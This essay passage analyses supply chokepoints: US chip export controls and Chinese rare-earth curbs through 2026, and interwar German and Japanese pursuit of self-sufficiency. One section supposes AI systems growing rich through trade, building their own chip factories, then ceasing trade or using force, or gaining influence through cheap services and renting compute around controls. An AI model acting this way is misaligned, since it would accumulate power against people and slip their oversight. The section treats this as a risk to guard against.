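A chokepoint is most useful as a threat, because once a government uses it, everyone who depends on the hub has a reason to build an alternative. The power a chokepoint gives therefore depends on how long the alternative would take to build.

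### Chips and rare earths, 2022 to 2026

The United States and China each control a chokepoint in the other's supply chain. American firms design the leading AI chips, and chip factories elsewhere rely on American technology. China mines about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and produces 91 per cent of the refined supply, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These metals are used in electric car motors and missiles.

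| Date | American measures | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| October 2023 | Revises the 2022 rules | |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
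| September and October 2025 | Extends restrictions to companies owned by listed firms | Controls more rare earths, and foreign goods that contain them |
| November 2025 | Suspends the September rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban for a year |
| January 2026 | Sets conditions for licensing some advanced chips for China | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese firms' use of American chips in other countries | Extends both suspensions into January 2027 |

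The American export controls began with rules issued on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of the controls, revised these rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, it extended the controls to certain foreign-made products to limit the production of advanced chips in China. The same month, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which many people saw as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's rules of October 2025 copied the American approach by covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains.

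American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. In January 2026, it set terms for selling some advanced chips to China. Under one condition, published in the Federal Register, a seller can't ship more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to users in the United States.

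That condition is almost a relative-gains rule written into law. If American users receive a million of a given chip, Chinese buyers can have up to 500,000, so both sides gain but China gets fewer chips. The rule is crude because it counts chips regardless of how either side uses them.

US export controls on AI chips have been hard to enforce. The dpa-AFX news report *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. Chinese firms could also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres without importing any. In May 2026, US officials said that companies with Chinese parents need licences wherever they are (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

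A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. The requirement doesn't cover the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. The rule fits Grieco's view that states worry most about gains that a rival could turn into military strength, since it aims to limit China's training of AI models.

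In early December 2026, the truce was due to end on 10 January 2027. China had extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls until that day, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. But exporters still needed licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, and Voice of America reports that it still prohibited exports for American military use. Washington had announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

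The dispute supports both the theorists of relative gains and their critics. Each government has given up profitable sales because it feared what the other would do with the goods. But the two countries still trade in most ordinary products, as Morrow would expect. In November 2025, each also suspended some of its newest measures, which suggests that each could hurt the other enough to make a truce worthwhile. Both also wanted lower tariffs, so how much the chokepoints alone contributed to the truce is hard to say.

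### What people might refuse to sell to an AI

People and AI systems could both gain from trade and still have reason to worry about how the gains are divided. In a hypothetical example, people start with 100 units of wealth and a group of AI systems starts with 1. With trade, people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 25 per cent. Without trade, the rates are 3 and 10 per cent.

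| Wealth after 26 years | With trade | Without trade |
|---|---|---|
| People | 356 | 216 |
| AI systems | 331 | 12 |

Trade leaves people about 65 per cent richer than they would have been without it. But it also raises the AI systems' wealth from one-eighteenth of people's to almost the same level. With those gains, the systems may be able to afford their own chip factories and power plants. They could then stop trading, or use force if it had become cheap enough.

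Morrow replies that people could spend part of their gain on protection. This works well if a dollar of protection cancels a dollar of attack. But suppose, in the example with gains of 10 and 14, that A needs ten dollars to cancel each dollar B spends. B can then wipe out A's whole gain by spending about 7 per cent of its own. People who want to trade safely with AI therefore need cheap protection as well as a good price.

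Snidal's argument is not very reassuring here, because competition pushes sellers to trade. If a cloud company refuses to rent chips to an AI with uncertain goals, it loses the business to a competitor, who keeps the profit while everyone else shares the risk. This is a security externality, so limiting such sales would probably take a common rule, which would have to cover other countries too.

Hirschman's reasoning applies when an AI is the generous partner. Suppose an AI system does a company's bookkeeping for almost nothing. The company gets most of the gain, but after ten years it may have no bookkeepers left and no records that a person can follow. The low price would be poor evidence of good intentions, since it could result from ordinary competition or be a way to gain influence.

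The chip controls suggest a middle course. People could trade freely with AI systems in most things and limit only what converts most easily into power, such as very large amounts of computing or control of chip factories. Such limits can fail, though. Chinese firms got around the American controls by renting chips they couldn't buy, and an AI could do the same through a company that didn't check who its customers were.

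## Why did interwar Japan and Germany seek self-sufficiency?

An export ban can weaken a rival but also give it a reason to seize what it can no longer buy. Germany and Japan are the clearest cases of large trading economies that turned to autarky and then to conquest. In the 1920s, both exported goods to pay for imports of food, oil and metals. By the end of 1941, both were fighting for territory that would supply these materials.

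### Germany, from the blockade to the Four-Year Plan

During the First World War, the British navy blockaded Germany. Food ran short, and estimates of the civilian deaths reach several hundred thousand. Many Germans concluded that a country can't rely on imports that an enemy fleet can stop.

Germany nevertheless went back to trading in the 1920s, until the Depression made trade much harder. The value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1933, partly because prices fell. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, and Britain followed in 1932. Britain had also let the pound fall, while Germany kept the mark at its old official value, which made German goods expensive abroad. German exports dropped from about 13.5 billion marks in 1929 to just over 4 billion in 1934.

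Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the central bank and the economics ministry, responded in 1934 with the New Plan. Importers needed a permit to get foreign currency, and officials favoured imports of weapons materials and food. Germany also agreed to swap goods with individual countries without using dollars or pounds, which helped it gain a hold over south-eastern Europe.

The New Plan rationed foreign currency but didn't end the shortage. As more Germans found work, they ate more, and rearmament used more imported metal. According to doc.surf's *Four Year Plan*, Schacht and the price commissioner, Carl Goerdeler, wanted to spend less on arms and turn away from autarky, while a faction around Hermann Göring wanted the opposite.

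Hitler sided with Göring in a secret memorandum of August 1936, published as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky* (1936). He wanted industry to complete the expansion of German fuel production within 18 months, mass-produce synthetic rubber and smelt as much German ore as possible. *The Important Decisions under the Hitler Administration in 1936* (Horiuchi, 2012) quotes the two demands behind the plan, that the army be operational and the economy fit for war within four years.

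Replacing imports was expensive. German ore contained 26 per cent iron and Swedish ore 45 per cent, so making a tonne of iron took about 3.8 tonnes of German ore, compared with 2.2 tonnes of Swedish ore. The synthetic petrol that German firms made from coal cost several times as much as imported petrol. Hitler called the cost of home-produced materials "quite irrelevant". He argued that an expensive tyre made in Germany was better than a cheap one that required imported rubber, which the country had no foreign currency to buy.

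His argument makes some economic sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rubber for a tyre costs 10 marks abroad and 25 marks at home. If each mark of foreign currency could instead buy copper worth 3 marks to the government, the imported rubber has an opportunity cost of 30 marks, and the synthetic rubber is cheaper. But foreign currency was scarce largely because rearmament used so much of it. If the government had ordered fewer weapons, so that a mark of foreign currency was worth only 1.5 marks in other uses, the imported rubber would have cost 15. Hitler ruled out ordering fewer weapons by insisting that no pace of rearmament could be too fast.

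He didn't expect the plan to make Germany fully self-sufficient. Farm yields could hardly rise any further, he wrote, so the plan offered only temporary relief until Germany could take more land. German farms raised their share of the country's food supply from about two-thirds in the late 1920s to just over four-fifths by 1938, but fuel remained a problem. Time's *Hitler Missed the Tanker*, a wartime article, estimated that German-controlled Europe needed at least 115 million barrels of oil a year and would probably produce at most 100 million, including 30 million of German synthetic petrol.

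### What Hitler told his commanders

On 5 November 1937 Hitler explained his plans to the heads of the armed services. His adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, wrote the minutes five days later, in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937). Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, point out that the commanders had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. That is a reason not to treat everything Hitler said as a fixed plan, but the minutes still record how he compared self-sufficiency with trade.

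Hitler thought Germany could produce enough coal, iron, light metals and edible fats, but not enough copper or tin. He thought it could make synthetic textiles only as long as its timber lasted. His answer on whether Germany could feed itself was a flat "No", so he believed it would have to trade or get more farmland.

Hitler distrusted trade because other countries might not honor their trade treaties, and because countries that had once exported food were building industries. Germany's imports also came over sea routes that Britain dominated, and he thought protecting these shipments was a bigger problem than getting the foreign currency to pay for them.

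Hitler therefore wanted farmland in Europe, and said he wasn't seeking more people. He estimated that annexing Austria and Czechoslovakia would provide food for 5 to 6 million people, provided Germany forced 3 million others to leave. On those figures, at least half the gain would have come from expelling people who would otherwise have eaten the food, so the inhabitants made the land less useful to him.

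He also thought Germany should act by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries were rearming and its lead would shrink. A food crisis might come in any year, and Germany wouldn't have the foreign currency to deal with it.

### What the Japanese army learned from Germany's defeat

In the ChinaTalk interview *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart says that the Japanese army had modelled itself on Germany's and was alarmed by Germany's defeat in 1918. The army studied the defeat and concluded that Germany had the best army in the war but lost because its economy needed imports that the British navy could stop.

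Japan was even more exposed than Germany. It had little heavy industry and came to import about 90 per cent of its oil, mostly from the United States, which its navy regarded as the most likely enemy. The army decided that Japan needed both a modern industrial economy and an empire with the raw materials to supply it.

In September 1931, Japanese officers stationed in Manchuria seized the region without their government's approval. Manchuria had coal and iron. Barnhart adds that it gave the army somewhere to try out a military-run economy, which parliament was resisting at home. It didn't give Japan oil. China's largest oilfield, Daqing, lay under the north of the region, but prospectors didn't find it until 1959.

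Japan tied the currencies of its empire to the yen, so it could buy Manchurian coal and soybeans without spending foreign currency. But its exports to this "yen bloc" earned only yen, and American oil companies wanted dollars. Japan often used materials bought with dollars to make machinery for Manchuria, and exporting the machinery there did not earn those dollars back.

In 1936 the Japanese army's programme became government policy. *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's chapter in a US Army history, lists its main aims, which included a "firm position" on the Asian mainland and expansion into South-East Asia for raw materials. Over the next five years the army grew from 20 divisions to 50.

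### The self-sufficiency trap

Barnhart's book *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) describes how Japan's pursuit of self-sufficiency defeated itself by first increasing the country's need for imports. To stop depending on imports, Japan had to build steelworks, machine factories and refineries, and for those it needed American scrap iron, machine tools and oil.

War with China, which began in July 1937, made the problem worse. The fighting used up stocks that the army had meant for industry. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) notes that it also deepened Japan's dependence on American oil. Japan tried to make fuel from coal, as Germany did, but the programme failed, according to Financial History (2020).

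Barnhart describes a "Total War" faction of Japanese officers that wanted to build up industry and considered it madness to fight China and the Soviet Union. The rival Imperial Way faction cared little about economics and wanted to secure Manchuria for an early war with the Soviet Union. Barnhart blames hotheads from that faction for the clash near Beijing that started the war with China. If he is right, the war was a mistake even by the standards of the programme for self-sufficiency.

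A country seeking self-sufficiency is most likely to fail when its preparations alarm the suppliers it still depends on. Suppose the programme takes five years and needs imports throughout. If the chance that suppliers cut the country off is 5 per cent in any year, the country has a 77 per cent chance of finishing. If suppliers see the programme as preparation for war and the yearly chance rises to 30 per cent, the chance of finishing drops to 17 per cent. A country that prepares quietly and attacks nobody is much more likely to succeed, but it also needs the programme less.

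### The embargo of 1941

The United States reduced its sales to Japan in stages as Japan expanded.

| Date | Japanese moves | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 1931 | Seizes Manchuria | Refuses to recognize the state Japan sets up there |
| July 1937 | Starts full-scale war in China | |
| July 1939 | | Gives notice of ending the 1911 trade treaty |
| July 1940 | | Bans sales of aviation petrol and some steel and scrap iron |
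| September 1940 | Enters northern Indochina and allies with Germany and Italy | Bans all exports of scrap iron |
| December 1940 and January 1941 | | Adds iron ore, steel, copper and nickel |
| July 1941 | Occupies southern Indochina | Freezes Japanese assets |
| August 1941 | | Stops selling oil |
| December 1941 | Attacks Pearl Harbor and South-East Asia | Declares war |

A supplier can become unreliable without meaning to harm the buyer. The United States imposed some of these measures partly because it was rearming and needed the materials itself. Barnhart adds that Washington first designed its export controls to keep strategic goods from Germany, but they hurt Japan more because Japan was less self-sufficient.

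Oil mattered most. By Record's figures, 75 to 80 per cent of Japan's imported oil came from the United States, or roughly 70 per cent of all the oil Japan used. President Roosevelt planned to release frozen Japanese funds for some oil purchases and tighten the restrictions from time to time, because he expected a complete ban to lead Japan to invade the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. But the officials handling the permits, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every application. When Roosevelt found out, he let the resulting ban stand.

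The freeze also disrupted Japan's trade with Latin America and Europe, because traders settled payments for it in the United States, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. Together these measures cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three-quarters.

Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought. The longer a country with a shrinking stock waits, the less time it can fight. If it has oil for 24 months and war doubles its consumption, it can fight for a year if it starts at once, but for only six months if it first spends a year on failed talks. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the planning board, told Japan's leaders in September that their fuel would run out by the following summer, even with strict civilian rationing.

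Japan's leaders could have ended the oil embargo by meeting the United States' demands to withdraw from China and Indochina and leave the alliance with Germany. Record argues that they saw this as giving up Japan's status as a great power, and feared that the United States would use oil again to demand Manchuria and even Korea. This was a commitment problem, because the United States could not bind itself never to repeat the threat.

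Some leaders still preferred a deal. Admiral Osami Nagano told the emperor that the navy had enough oil for a year and a half of war, doubted that it could win decisively in that time, and advised him to drop the German alliance and settle with Washington. The army disagreed. Morton also reports that on 24 July, the day before Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral. Nothing came of the offer. Japan's leaders either wanted control as well as supplies or didn't believe the guarantee would last.

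Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies in 1942, but this did not secure its oil supply, because the oil still had to be shipped home and American submarines sank much of Japan's tanker fleet.

### Lost markets or a wish for empire?

Copeland's theory that leaders act on the trade they expect fits Japan in the autumn of 1941 well. Japan depended heavily on imports and expected them to end. But its own conquests had provoked the embargo, and the United States was willing to restore trade if Japan gave them up. The theory also does less to explain why Japan seized Manchuria ten years earlier, when it could still buy all the American oil it could pay for.

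The theory fits Germany less well. Hitler's complaints about trade in 1937 are consistent with it, but he had already called for land in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the mid-1920s, when German trade was recovering. In June 1941 he invaded the Soviet Union, which had been sending Germany grain and other raw materials under a treaty. He may have feared depending on Stalin, but a leader who cared only about keeping his supplies would have been unlikely to attack his supplier.

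In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the historian Adam Tooze takes Germany's shortage of land and raw materials seriously. He argues that Hitler feared the United States would overshadow Europe because it had a continent's worth of both, and that Hitler saw this danger through his racist and antisemitic beliefs. The shortage was real, but it didn't make conquest necessary. After 1945, West Germany and Japan had less land than before and took in millions of refugees and returning settlers, yet both grew far richer by exporting manufactured goods. They could do so partly because the United States kept its market open to them and protected the sea routes.

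Foreign tariffs strengthened the case for autarky in both countries, but they don't appear to have been the main cause in Japan. British India raised its duty on foreign cotton cloth to 75 per cent in 1933, after Japanese exports had surged, but by then Japan had held Manchuria for more than a year. Raw silk, Japan's main export to the United States, stayed duty-free under the American tariff of 1930. Japanese silk farmers suffered because Americans bought less and prices collapsed.

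Domestic politics probably mattered more. Barnhart explains that Japan's army and navy answered only to the emperor, who was a figurehead, so prime ministers had no say in defence policy. In Germany, Hitler could overrule Schacht. In both countries, exporters who stood to lose from a war had little power to stop it, which removed one of the ways trade is supposed to keep the peace.

### Britain turned inward too

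Britain imported more than half of its food and also retreated from world trade, but it didn't try to produce everything at home or start a war for farmland. At Ottawa in 1932 it agreed with Canada, Australia and other parts of the empire to favour one another's goods. The empire's share of British imports rose from under a third to about two-fifths by 1938.

A move away from open trade therefore doesn't have to lead to conquest. But Britain already had an empire, most of which it had taken by force, and a navy that could protect its shipping, so its leaders had good reason to trust their supply routes. German leaders distrusted the same sea routes because Britain controlled them. The Ottawa agreements made it harder for Japan and Germany to sell in the empire, so the steps Britain took for its own security made other countries less secure.

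### When does a trading economy stop trusting its markets?

For most of the 1930s, Japan and Germany could buy nearly everything they needed, provided they could pay. Their leaders distrusted the market because they feared losing access to it in a war. Likely enemies controlled essential supplies or the routes to them, and the blockade of Germany in 1914–1918 had shown how much harm cutting off supplies could do. Plans for conquest made the danger much greater, since the countries that could cut off trade were the ones most likely to oppose the conquest. A government that expected peace could have relied on the same suppliers with much less risk.

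Two cases can't show how often such dependence leads to war, especially since historians study them because they ended in war. They also aren't fully independent, because the Japanese army took its main lesson from Germany's defeat in the First World War. Italy fits the pattern, since it began pursuing autarky after the League of Nations imposed sanctions for its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. But it was also a dictatorship seeking to expand, so none of the three cases shows what a cautious government would have done with the same shortages.

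Denmark, a smaller country, relied on exporting butter and bacon, mostly to Britain. When Britain limited its purchases in the 1930s, the Danes negotiated quotas. They were too weak to take what they needed by force and didn't want to try. Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940, and Danish farmers then sold their butter and bacon to the Germans.
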